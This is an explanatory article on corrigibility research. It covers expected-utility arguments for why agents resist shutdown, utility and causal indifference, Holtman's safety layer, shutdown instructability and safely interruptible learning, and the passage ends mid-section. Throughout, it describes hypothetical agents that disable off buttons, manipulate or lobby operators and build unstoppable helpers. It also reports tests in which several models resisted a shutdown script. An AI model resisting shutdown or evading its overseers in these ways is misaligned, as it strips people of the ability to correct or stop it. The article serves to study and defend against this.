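# Corrigibility: what has been proved about shutting down or recalling an AI system, and what a design can claim

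## What it means to say that an AI system can be shut down

An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction, modification and shutdown by its legitimate overseers and does not work against them. The overseers may be the developers who built the system, the operator who runs it, or a court or regulator with authority over both. Anyone with access can halt and rewrite ordinary software, so the property hardly needed a name until researchers considered systems that plan, which can take their own off switches into account when planning. Robert Miles suggested the word "corrigibility" in 2014. In October of that year the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, released a paper titled *Corrigibility*. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) presented it as describing a new problem area.

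In the theory, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule that determines which action it takes after a given set of observations. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely the action is to produce each outcome. Suppose a delivery robot can take a route with an 80% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 20% chance of an outcome worth 0. The expected utility of that route is 8, so a robot that maximizes expected utility takes it over a route with a guaranteed outcome worth 7. Saying that the robot "prefers" the first route means only that this route has the higher expected utility. Large language models contain no explicit table of such numbers, and philosophers dispute how well this description fits them, but most of the proofs about shutdown assume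 an agent of roughly this kind.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they list four conditions as a minimum:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the fault.
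4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct or stop it, even as it modifies itself or builds other agents, which must be corrigible too.

The later conditions close gaps that the first leaves. An agent that shuts down whenever its button is pressed could still persuade the operator never to press it. It could let the wire to the button corrode. It could also hand its work to a second program that has no button, then shut down on request while the work continued.

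Some writers require less than this full list. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) stays close to the first condition but replaces the button with any kind of shutdown request. He requires compliance only in specified circumstances, since people may want different behaviour in different settings. An autopilot that shut off in mid-air on request, for example, would not be safe. Either version of corrigibility is attractive because it doesn't require a full account of what people value. Nayebi (2026) describes it as a more neutral target for that reason, since the designers may have got the goal wrong as long as they can still correct it.

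### Why a goal-directed agent may avoid shutdown

Take an agent that assigns 10 to running on and finishing its task, and 0 to being off. An operator will press the off button with probability one half. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected utility is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

Suppose it can also disable the button, with certainty, at a cost of 1 in time and effort. Then it runs on in every case and its expected utility is

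10 − 1 = 9.

Nine is more than five, so the agent disables the button. Shutdown scores 0 only because a machine that is off does not finish the task, and no term in the sum represents fear or a wish to live.

The conclusion depends on the numbers. The agent does better to disable the button whenever the value it gives up by doing so is less than the probability of a press multiplied by the value that a press would destroy, which here means anything below 5. If the operator presses the button only one time in twenty, leaving it alone is worth 9.5, and the agent does so. If being off is worth 8, the two options tie, and above 8 the agent has no reason to interfere. Soares and colleagues prove that, for any action that requires the agent to give up some value and makes a press less likely, the agent will take the action if the value of being off is low enough. If that value is set too high,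 the agent has a reason to get its own button pressed, and the formal button model begins from this difficulty.

An obvious repair is to penalise the agent for tampering. A penalty of 6 for disabling the button lowers the value of that option from 9 to 3, below the 5 for leaving the button alone. But suppose the agent can instead persuade the operator that nothing is wrong, for a net value of 8. The tampering penalty does not apply, so the agent prefers persuasion. If a penalty for deception is added, the agent still gains from any way of influencing the operator that the written definition of deception fails to cover. Soares and colleagues criticise this approach partly because search processes do find such gaps. They cite an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, and one of the resulting circuits used its own board tracks as a radio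 to pick up signals from nearby computers. Their deeper objection is that the penalised agent still searches for a way round its makers. They argue that if a program is doing this, something has already gone wrong, even if everyone expects the search to fail.

The same reasoning applies to changing an agent's goal. If an agent maximizes one utility function and learns that its programmers meant to give it another, switching to the intended function would score badly under its current one. Knowing what the programmers intended does not by itself give the agent a reason to let them make the correction.

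Soares and colleagues say that it is easy to make a less powerful agent stop at the press of a button. They say the problem starts when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking access to the button, manipulating the people who might press it, or building a successor that has no button. They do not expect anyone to install their button on a real agent, and it serves instead as a small model for studying the wider problem.

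### The worry before it had a name

In a 1951 BBC broadcast, Alan Turing imagined machines that think more intelligently than people do. He said that even if people kept them subservient, for instance "by turning off the power at strategic moments", humans as a species ought to feel greatly humbled. He assumed there that the switch would work, and the harm he described was to human pride. In another talk from about the same time, however, he expected machines to take control at some stage. Much later, *The Off-Switch Game*, which models a robot with an off switch, took up Turing's remark and considered how hard it would really be to switch off a misbehaving agent.

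Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, doubted that people would always know in time to switch a machine off. His paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) points out that human control depends on feedback, in which a person sees what is happening and then acts. When a machine handles its data faster than its operators can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because no signal tells him where his limbs are. His other example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The factory does nothing to keep itself running, but its owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machone once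 they have started it, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they want.

Omohundro (2008) introduced the argument from the agent's own goal, claiming that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers took special precautions. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), a later piece on his website, responds to the common reassurance that one can always unplug the robot. It explains that an unplugged robot wins no games, so preventing the unplugging becomes a means to winning them. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reported that his nine-year-old nephew easily explained this to friends, while some adults in his audiences had angrily disputed it.

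In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalised the point as the instrumental convergence thesis. Some means, such as survival, would help an agent reach almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People don't have a drive to file tax returns, for example, but they file them to avoid trouble that would get in the way of their other aims. Bostrom added that survival may matter less to software than to people, because a program that can copy itself has little reason to protect any one copy and more reason to protect the goal that all the copies share. Anyone who wants to shut down such a program therefore has to find out how many copies are running.

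Some critics replied that a machine has no reason to resist unless somebody programs it to preserve itself. The calculation above is a counterexample, since it contains no such instruction. Thorstad (2026) makes a better objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, which separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis: that survival would help an agent reach a goal, and that the agent will pursue survival. The second does not follow from the first. Thorstad observes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Similarly, an agent that gave enough weight to its operators' wishes would not interfere with the shutdown button.

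In the arithmetic, such a weight is the same as the fine that Soares and colleagues reject, because both are subtracted from the 9. But a fine applies only to a list of forbidden acts, so the agent gains by finding an act that is missing from the list. A broad regard for what the operators want would count against unlisted acts too. The disagreement is therefore about whether training can produce this broad regard and whether anyone could distinguish it from the list, and the arithmetic cannot settle either question. It proves that an agent with this utility function and these options will disable its button, but deciding whether a given system is such an agent requires evidence about that system.

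### Three claims that people run together

"This system can be shut down" may mean that the system will not resist a stop, that people can stop its actions whether or not it resists, or that an outside authority, such as a regulator, can order the stop and have it carried out. Each of these claims can be true while the others are false.

Whether a system is corrigible, whether its operator can stop it, and whether anyone has the legal power to order a stop are separate questions. A warehouse robot that would disable its off button if it could is not corrigible, but its operator can still stop it if its power runs through a breaker in a locked room. A robot that would obey a stop command won't receive one if its radio link has failed. A company may be able to halt its system within a second even though no law lets anyone compel it to do so. A court may have the authority to order a stop, but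 the order achieves little if strangers have already downloaded the software and run it on their own machines.

Soares and colleagues care most about non-resistance. They think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a sufficiently capable one may find a way round barriers that its builders thought were solid. This is a fair warning against relying on barriers alone. But barriers have an advantage over good motives, because an engineer can inspect them without knowing anything about the system's goals. The two protections fail for different reasons, and having one does not give a designer the other.

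"Stopping" a system can mean shutdown, interruption or recall. Shutdown ends the system's operation, so it takes no further actions. An interruption overrides its actions temporarily, as when a worker steers the robot round a spill and then lets it carry on. A recall takes a system already in use out of service, by its provider's decision or on an authority's order, though the law may define the term more exactly. These differences change the system's incentives. If pressing the button only pauses the agent above and lowers its payoff from 10 to 9, then leaving the button alone is worth 9.5 and disabling it is worth 9, so the agent has no incentive to tamper with it. Interruption raises a separate question for a learning system, because the overrides become part of the experience it learns from. Recall reaches further than shutdown or interruption because it has to cover every copy in service,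 including those on customers' machines.

### What can support a claim

The weakest support for the claim that a system can be shut down is a statement, from its developer or from the system itself when asked, that it accepts shutdown. Such a statement may be false. It is especially poor evidence about an agent with a reason to avoid correction, because that agent has the same reason to say it welcomes correction.

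It is better to test the actual system by putting it in a situation, issuing a stop and recording what happens. The result holds for the situations tried, and small changes to them can alter it greatly. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three of the models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of cases. With an added instruction to comply with shutdown, GPT-5 resisted in 0% of cases, o3 in 2% and Grok 4 in 72%. A developer who tested only one wording could have reported almost any of these figures. Thorstad adds that the task involved nothing harmful, so the experiment does not show how the models would behave in one that did. Compliance in every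 test can also mislead, since, as Soares and colleagues note, an agent might behave as its programmers intend only until it is powerful enough to escape correction.

A proof about a mathematical model covers every case in the model, including those no tester thought of, but it does not show that a real system resembles the model. The theorem that Soares and colleagues prove about tampering concerns an agent that acts once, observes whether someone has pressed the shutdown button, acts once more, and maximizes expected utility without error at both steps. They also assume that the programmers can already write down a utility function that rewards safe shutdown, which they call unrealistic. A test covers only a handful of situations, but it examines the real system, so for some purposes it is at least as useful as a proof.

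A proof about the code that runs can partly close that gap. Consider a short program that sits between an agent and the network and forwards the agent's commands only while a switch is on. A proof might establish that once the switch is off, the program forwards nothing more, whatever the agent sends. That would strongly support the claim that people can stop any of the agent's actions that pass through the program. It would not establish whether the agent has another route to the outside, whether the hardware executes the code correctly, what happens to commands forwarded just before the switch was turned off, or whether the agent is willing to stop. No proof about code can establish that an authority can have the switch turned off, because that depends on law and on the people who control the switch. The best evidence for that is a past order that a provider carried out.

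## 2010 to 2023: Making an agent indifferent to its off button

An agent that expects a utility of 10 if it keeps running and 0 if it is shut down has a reason to resist shutdown, and a penalty for tampering with the off button doesn't remove the difference between those two values. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) proposed removing it by changing the agent's utility function so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not somebody stops it.

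Armstrong imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI whose motives nobody fully understands. The explosives alone do not make the AI behave, because it can plan to seize them, the detonator or the person. If it counted being blown up as no worse than succeeding, a plan without that extra step would be simpler and less likely to fail, so the AI would most likely leave the detonator alone. It might still turn against people, because indifference removes only its reason to take over the means of stopping it. People would still need the explosives to stop it.

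The construction needs an event X with two possible results, for instance X = 1 if the detonator fires and X = 0 if it does not. It groups the possible worlds that share the same history up to X. For each world in the group where X = 1, it takes the world's utility, subtracts the average utility of the X = 1 worlds, and adds the average utility of the X = 0 worlds. The X = 1 and X = 0 worlds then have the same average utility. Armstrong proves that an agent maximizing the corrected function makes the same decisions before X however likely X = 1 is. The designer needs access to the original utility function but does not have to understand it.

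He warned that X should be something like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays constant. If the AI could work out beforehand that X = 0 was impossible, the correction would require dividing zero by zero. He also warned that an AI that rewrites itself might undermine the scheme while leaving the correction in place, for example by raising the value of defecting in worlds where X never happens.

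A designer could instead make the agent believe that X = 1 is impossible. *AI indifference through utility manipulation* advises against this because the agent would still prefer one result to the other, so it might act to restore its old beliefs once it worked out that people had changed them.

### The button model

Soares and colleagues applied the idea to a shutdown button. Their agent acts once before a possible press and once after it. The programmers have written two utility functions. The normal one, N, is a first attempt at stating their goals and may contain mistakes. The other, S, rewards shutting down safely. The problem is to combine N and S into a single function that meets five requirements:

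1. If somebody presses the button, the agent has a reason to shut down.
2. The agent has no reason to prevent a press.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or cause anyone else to.
4. It has a reason to build other agents, whether helpers or successors, only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it maximizes N.

The simplest combination uses N if nobody presses the button and gives a fixed score for shutting down if somebody does. If that score is too low, the agent again has an incentive to prevent a press, and if it is too high, the agent has an incentive to seek one. An agent that wants a press but cannot reach its own button might do harm on purpose to make the programmers press it. A score exactly equal to the value of continuing to run would avoid both problems, but only until that value changed. An agent that won a lottery would have more to lose from shutdown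 and would start protecting itself. After a heavy loss, it would start trying to get its button pressed.

Soares and colleagues therefore calculate the score from the agent's own expectations. If nobody presses, the agent receives N. If somebody presses, it receives S plus a correction f, which depends on its first action a:

f(a) = E[N | no press; a] − E[S | press; a].

Here E[N | no press; a] is the average of N over the cases in which the agent takes action a and no press follows. The correction f adds the value the agent could have expected from continuing to run and subtracts the value it expects from shutting down. By the time of the press, the agent has already taken its first action, so f adds the same amount to every remaining option. This leaves the ranking of those options under S unchanged, and the agent shuts down.

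Take the agent from the earlier example, for which running on is worth 10, being off is worth 0, and the probability of a press is one half. The correction is 10 − 0 = 10. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected utility is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0 + 10) = 10.

If the agent gives up 1 to disable the button, it keeps running in every case and gets 10 − 1 = 9. The correction raises the value of leaving the button alone from 5 to 10, so the agent leaves it alone. The probability of a press no longer matters, since the agent gets 10 whether or not the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues prove in general that the agent will not give up any amount of N, however small, to make a press more or less likely.

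An unwelcome consequence of the same theorem is that the agent may leave its button broken. Suppose the wire to the button has corroded, so that a press no longer reaches the agent, and repairing it would lower the agent's utility by 1. If the agent ignores the fault, it keeps running and gets 10. If it repairs the wire, it gets 9 whether or not the button is pressed, because the correction makes the two outcomes equal. The agent therefore does not repair the wire.

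### What the correction fails to protect

With a dead wire, the agent never sees the press and S never comes into play. But even when the wire works, penalising the agent heavily under S for failing to stop does not help. Soares and colleagues show this with an agent that starts a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. Suppose that software which halts the cranes on a press takes extra work, so that N is 9 with it and 10 without it, and that S is 0 if everything halts and −1,000 if the cranes keep moving. With the halting software, the correction is 9 − 0 = 9, and the agent gets 9 whether or not anyone presses the button. Without it, the correction is 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, so after a press the agent gets −1,000 + 1,010 = 10. The correction grows with the penalty and cancels it, so the agent skips the extra work and builds cranes that keep moving after a press.

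This follows from two of the requirements together. An agent that follows N exactly until the button is pressed will always take the action that ranks higher under N, however small the difference and whatever the effect on its ability to stop. But an agent that maintains its shutdown equipment must sometimes take an action that ranks lower. Soares and colleagues do not say how much lower would be acceptable. They point out that requiring maintenance "at all costs" would not work, because the agent might then use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

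The corrected agent also bets badly. Before the button is pressed, it acts exactly like an agent that maximizes N and believes no press will come. For example, a wager that gains 1 if nobody presses the button and loses 1,000 if somebody does will lose 499.5 on average when the chance of a press is 50%. The agent values this wager at 11, compared with 10 for declining, because the correction compensates the agent for any loss that follows a press.

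The agent can also gain by causing the button to be pressed. Soares and colleagues describe a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. Suppose it can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Every case without a press is then a case of heads, so the average of N over those cases is 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 after tails too. The agent therefore builds the arm, although the coin still lands tails half the time and the arm only ensures that the agent is shut down when it does. If someone else has installed an arm that presses the button on heads, the agent has a reason to remove it.

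This is fairly harmless with a coin, but an agent that expected people to shut it down after an event that N rated very highly would have a reason to change those people. An agent with no access to its button might commit itself to destructive acts after every outcome that N rated poorly, so that somebody would press the button.

Soares and colleagues thought the coin problem might be fixable. They found the crane problem harder, because compensating the agent for what it loses in a shutdown is central to the method. They also left open what S should contain. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building, abandoning the controls at once could endanger bystanders, but dismantling the building first might keep parts of the agent running for days.

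### Setting the button by hand

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) presented another indifferent agent, for cases where an agent learns its values from people and would gain by manipulating what they teach it. Soares and colleagues report that Armstrong's version avoids the failure with successors but can still take bad gambles, because it acts as if it held false beliefs.

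The cure they had suggested for the coin was to replace conditional reasoning with counterfactual reasoning. Taylor took this route in 2016 with a method now known as causal indifference. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, write it as a choice of the plan that maximizes

E[N | do(no press)] + E[S | do(press)].

The word "do" comes from causal modelling and means that the agent sets the button's state directly in its model of the world, leaving everything that happened earlier unchanged. The agent can infer that the coin landed heads from learning that nobody pressed the button, but it can't infer anything about the coin from setting the button to "not pressed". The first term is therefore 5 with or without the arm, so the agent has no reason to build one.

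The repair example also has a different result. Let S be 0 for a proper shutdown and −20 for a failure to stop. An agent that ignores the corroded wire scores 10 in the imagined world without a press and −20 in the one with a press, for a total of −10. Repairing the wire scores 9 + 0 = 9, so the agent repairs it. By the same arithmetic, it writes the halting software for its cranes. Disabling a working button would score 9 − 20 = −11, while leaving it alone scores 10 + 0 = 10, so the agent leaves it alone.

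One drawback is that the designer fixes the weights of the two imagined worlds, and these need not match the real chances of a press. An agent that gives them equal weight will prepare for a press just as thoroughly even if one comes only once in a thousand years. Another drawback, identified by Carey and Everitt, is that the agent has no incentive to keep people properly informed. It will not try to influence the decision to press, but it may do nothing to help an operator see that a press is needed.

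### Events that an agent can rig

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, gathered these techniques into a general toolkit. They call an event unriggable if nothing the agent does can change its probability, as with a distant quantum measurement. An agent with a mechanical arm could rig a button within its reach. The distinction partly explains the trouble with the coin. Armstrong had recommended his 2010 correction for events with constant probabilities, but the 2015 model applied a similar correction to an event the agent could arrange.

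Their running example is a robot that works at a concert. At the door it decides who gets a wristband marked "18 and over", and later it serves drinks at the bar. Half the customers are old enough to drink, and judging by appearance gives the right answer two times in three. The robot loses a point for asking to see identification. It also loses a point if a human, who checks one person in a hundred at random, finds that it got the wristband wrong. At the bar it gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without. If the robot judged by appearance at the door, it would score an average of 149/300 per customer, or about 0.5. Instead it gives everybody a wristband and serves them all, which scores 0.99.

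One repair makes the bar reward depend on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identification. The robot cannot rig the answer, because the answer depends only on the customer's age. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that this does not suit a designer who wants people to have real control through the event, since what people actually do no longer affects that reward. Another repair has the robot behave as if the human always checks. The designer gives a constant reward in every case where the human doesn't check, which makes those cases irrelevant to the robot's choices. This repair uses the bad betting that Soares and colleagues complained of. An agent that receives a constant amount on heads will bet on tails at any odds, just as it would if it thought heads impossible. The constant reward is equivalent to that belief only when the agent cannot rig the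 event.

The method closest to the shutdown button lets a designer replace one reward function with another partway through the job. Just after the change, the robot receives a reward equal to the value it could still have expected under the old function, minus the value it expects under the new one. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that, with this reward, the robot acts optimally for the old function before the change and for the new one afterwards. At the concert, a robot that switches from the door reward to the bar reward gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and later serves anyone who has one.

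They also point out that the agent has no reason to keep this correction, because deleting it would not change the agent's expected reward. They suggest shrinking the deduction by a tiny fraction to make the correction more stable, and they think the agent would probably still behave as the theorem says. They hope later work will go beyond indifference to corrigibility proper, in which an agent actively helps people improve its goals.

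### Holtman's safety layer

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, made the much stronger claim that his safety layer adds corrigibility to "arbitrarily advanced utility maximizing agents". He developed the proofs alongside a simulator in which an agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. The agent receives a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps the public decides to get rid of petrol cars and presses a button that changes the reward for a petrol car to −2. In any step, the agent can build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

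Without a correction, the agent lobbied for delay whenever it had any lobbying power. Holtman then paid it a correction at the moment of the press, equal to

V(normal) − V(after press).

V(normal) is the total discounted reward that an agent with the normal goals could still have collected from that point. V(after press) is the total that an agent with the post-press goals can collect from the same point. With this correction, the agent did not lobby at any of the settings shown. It built petrol cars for six steps, accepted the press, and switched to electric cars.

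Holtman's main change to the 2015 model by Soares and colleagues was to put the agent's reward function inside the simulated world, where the agent or anything else might overwrite it. An agent that plans by its current reward function then has a reason to preserve it, because a successor with other goals would do worse by that function. In the 2015 model the utility function lies outside the simulated world, so nothing can damage it and the agent has no reason to guard it. Holtman argued that this modelling choice accounted for part of Soares and colleagues' negative result.

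This applies to the post-press goals as well, provided there is some chance of a press. V(after press) is calculated for an agent whose post-press goals are intact. An agent that has spoiled those goals gets less than that after a press, and the correction does not make up the difference. Using the earlier numbers, suppose a proper shutdown is worth 0, but an agent with rewritten goals would do something worth −5 after a press. If the button is pressed, that agent gets −5 + (10 − 0) = 5. If the probability of a press is one half, the rewrite reduces the agent's expected value from 10 to 7.5.

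But if the tools needed after the press break, V(after press) falls for any agent, and the correction rises to match, as it did with the cranes. In one simulation, electric-car production was due to fail at step 10 unless the agent gave up one car at step 3. The agent kept the car, and once production failed it had nothing useful left to do. Holtman therefore added a sixth requirement, that the agent maintain whatever it needs for minimally successful shutdown behaviour. He enforced it with a penalty of 10,000 whenever V(after press) fell below a set minimum. The agent then gave up the car.

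When the agent chose a helper to run a second petrol-car line, the penalty also made it prefer one that obeyed stop signals. Without the penalty, it had been indifferent between that helper and an unstoppable one at the same price. But the penalty does not apply to a helper that makes only petrol engines, because the reward after the button is pressed counts finished cars. For that case, Holtman relied on an expectation that advanced agents will usually want helpers they can stop and redirect for their own purposes.

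An indifferent agent can also be led to tamper with its button by a slight advantage. The agent left the button alone when pressing or disabling it reduced that step's output by 1%, but did one or the other when this raised output by 1%. The designer therefore has to make tampering difficult. Holtman proposed a remote centre that keeps sending the agent signed permission to continue, with a missing signal treated as a press of the button. To keep operating against the centre's wishes, the agent would have to break the encryption or attack the centre to get its key. This part of the design relies on ordinary security engineering and is only as good as the protection around the centre.

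Another drawback of the layer is that, until the button is pressed, the agent invests as if that will never happen. In one run, it stopped production at step 6 to build a better petrol line, and the button was pressed before it could use the line.

### What the proof covers

Holtman's formal proof depends on three conditions. The agent's best action must always leave its reward function intact, and neither the values that the reward functions compute nor the physics of the world may depend on which reward function is installed in the agent. Under these conditions, he proves that the agent acts on its post-press goals once the button is pressed, and on its normal goals, adjusted by the penalty, until then. These are requirements 1 and 5 in the numbering of Soares and colleagues.

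His case for the other requirements is less formal. The agent leaves the button alone if tampering has a large enough downside and the normal goals contain no separate reason to tamper. It builds stoppable helpers partly because of the penalty and partly because of the expectation about advanced agents. It maintains its equipment if the world is not hostile to that maintenance.

Holtman gives two examples of a hostile world. In one, an unstoppable weasel chews through the agent's wiring and scrambles its goals, which no design could survive. In the other, a cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its correction. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, then resumed lobbying. A large penalty for changing its goals raised the number of cars needed to just over 5,000, but it would also lead the agent to devote many resources to guarding against giant meteorites.

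The wording of the abstract started a dispute in 2021. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, had not yet read Holtman's but said he would be very surprised if it fulfilled such large claims. Alex Turner, who works on the mathematics of power-seeking, had read about six pages. He objected to a sentence in the introduction that presents the layer as proved correct for utility-maximizing agents. He argued that if this were true, anyone could supply a powerful agent, a utility function and a description of its environment, and get back an agent guaranteed not to obstruct its own deactivation. He said that would be a breakthrough, and that he did not know how to begin even defining the property to be proved. He also asked how an agent's model of the world would distinguish a person pressing the button from a rock falling on it. He thought indifference written into the agent's incentives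 was necessary for corrigibility but not enough.

Holtman answered that by "corrigible" he meant the six listed properties under the stated conditions, and that he had never promised zero risk. His agent does not need to tell whether a person or a rock pressed the button, because any press stops it. He preferred an occasional accidental stop to relying on a classifier in an emergency. He advised against building systems that rebuild their own reasoning from the ground up.

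Turner fairly criticized the abstract, in which Holtman describes what an agent "will not resist" and indicates the conditions only with phrases such as "non-hostile universes". Holtman sets out the conditions at length in the body of the paper, and Turner said he was primarily judging the abstract. A designer who uses the layer can claim that, in worlds that satisfy the three conditions, an ideal planner with these reward functions will switch goals when someone presses the button. Holtman later found a case in which an agent that meets all six requirements still lobbies for other reasons.

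### Shutdown instructability

So far each method changes the agent's incentives. Carey and Everitt start from the behaviour that people want, and then examine which methods produce it. In their model the agent acts, a human decides whether to request shutdown, the agent acts again, and the system either shuts down or does not. Shutdown includes any helpers the agent has created. The model also contains the human's own utility, with zero as a neutral level. An agent is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

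- Obedience: if the human requests shutdown, the system shuts down. This must hold even for requests that would not normally arise.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information available, letting the agent continue is worse than stopping it. The agent must act so that this stays true.
- Caution: shutting the agent down never leaves the human below the neutral level, on average.

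Caution is needed because an agent could otherwise obey every shutdown request and hide nothing, yet make itself so indispensable to an electricity network that a sensible operator would never dare to request a shutdown.

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-instructable agent has an expected value of at least zero for the human. When continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant human asks the agent to stop, and the obedient agent does. In all other cases continuing is at least as good as stopping, and caution guarantees that stopping does no harm on average. For example, a chatbot's conversation might be worth 1 to half its users and −1 to the other half, while ending it is worth 0. If the chatbot doesn't manipulate anyone and stops on request, the unhappy users end the conversation and the average value across all users is 0.5.

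A chatbot could reach the same average by working out which users were unhappy and shutting down for them, whatever they asked. Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown aligned if it stops whenever stopping is better for the human, with or without a request. Every shutdown-instructable agent is also shutdown aligned, but not the reverse. In one of their examples, the agent manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, yet still stops at the right times. If that user wanted only obedience, the agent's value to them would be −1. Shutdown alignment alone does not guarantee that an agent remains at least as good for people as shutting it down if their values and behaviour change. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together do guarantee this, as long as the change leaves people vigilant.

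The definition covers most of the four informal conditions for corrigibility, including that the shutdown equipment works and that the agent's helpers can be stopped, but it allows some manipulation. An agent could meet it while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, provided it also did something, such as curing cancer, that left them better off on balance. The definition also applies to an agent paired with a particular human, so a developer who showed that an agent met it with an alert operator could not claim the same for a tired one.

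Carey and Everitt examine four methods. They distinguish full instructability from a weak form, in which the agent obeys the requests that actually occur but might ignore others.

| Method | What it achieves | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Weak instructability | An indifferent agent leaves the human vigilant. It can still obey after whatever it does first. Both instructions are always possible. Stopping is never harmful on average. |
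| Causal indifference | Full instructability | With a large enough penalty for failing to stop, the best plan leaves the human vigilant and is cautious. Some obedient plan exists. |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns and serves the human's values | Shutdown alignment | The agent knows the human's values and what the human sees, and it controls shutdown. The human never requests shutdown needlessly. |
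| Constrained optimisation, with obedience, vigilance and caution as fixed limits | Full instructability | Some plan meets all three limits, and the agent can calculate them correctly. |

For both kinds of indifference, the result depends on the assumption that an agent with no interest in the request will leave its human vigilant. But an agent with nothing to gain from deceiving its operator might still leave the operator ignorant. Utility indifference also requires that the agent remain able to obey after its first action, which the unstoppable cranes prevent. Causal indifference requires only that some obedient plan exist, because the agent then has a reason to choose it.

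Constrained optimisation is Carey and Everitt's own proposal, and its proof is immediate because its three limits are the conditions in the definition. The limits are hard to calculate because vigilance and caution both depend on the human's true utility function. A designer who had that function could tell the agent to maximise it and would have little need for a button. Carey and Everitt therefore treat the definition as a target for methods that need less knowledge. AI advisers that debate a plan might help keep an operator vigilant, and a preference for small or reversible effects might make an agent more cautious. Carey and Everitt expect some of these methods to fall short, because the definition requires vigilance with probability one.

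## 2016 to 2021: Learning algorithms that interruption does not bias

An indifferent agent begins with a utility function that a designer can correct, but a learning agent has to learn what to do from experience. If people often interrupt it during learning, it may learn to avoid interruptions or to seek them.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number called a reward. It looks for the policy that collects the most reward in the long run, usually discounting rewards so that later ones count for less.

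Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a warehouse robot that receives 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it receives nothing. Leaving aside the walk to the door, working outside now pays

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

on average, which is less than 0.6. The robot learns to stay in and sort boxes, although its designers rated the outdoor job as more important. Their reward function was correct, and the bias came entirely from the shutdowns. A robot with more options might learn to disable the button.

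### The definition

Utility indifference would compensate the robot for the lost reward. Orseau and Armstrong instead override the robot's actions for a while, so that to the learning algorithm it looks as if the robot had chosen those actions itself. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

- An initiation function, I, takes the history so far and returns a number from 0 to 1. It might return 1 when an operator sends a signal, or when the robot is about to go over a cliff.
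- A number θ, also from 0 to 1, limits how often the interruption takes effect.
- An interruption policy chooses the actions during the interruption, for example by backing away or standing still.

The agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ × I, and otherwise follows its own base policy. The factor θ is part of the agent, and limits the chance that the agent obeys once somebody has pressed the button. It is not the chance that somebody presses the button.

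Safe interruptibility is defined by the gap between the reward that the best possible policy would collect and the reward that the base policy would collect. Both are measured from the agent's actual history, including interruptions, but assume no further interruptions. The base policy is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, θ can rise to 1 while this gap shrinks to zero. A weaker version requires only the average gap over time to shrink to zero, which allows lapses as long as they become rare.

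A safely interruptible agent therefore ends up acting as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. This can differ from the behavior that gets the most reward given the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong show with an example that can be pictured as two rooms. In the first room, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is, while action a gives 1 and takes it to the second room. There, a gives 1 again, but an interruption forces the agent to take b, which gives 0. Each step's delay halves the value of a reward. Without interruptions, always choosing a is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and staying in the first room with b is worth 1.8. If at least half the visits to the second room end in an interruption, choosing a is worth less than 1.75, so an agent that takes the interruptions into account will stay forever in the first room, where nobody interrupts it.

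### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning is a standard algorithm that keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. The entry estimates the total discounted reward from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. When an action earns reward r and leads to state s′, the algorithm moves the entry towards

r + γ × (the highest entry for s′),

where γ is the discount. Interruptions do not bias the result, for the following reasons:

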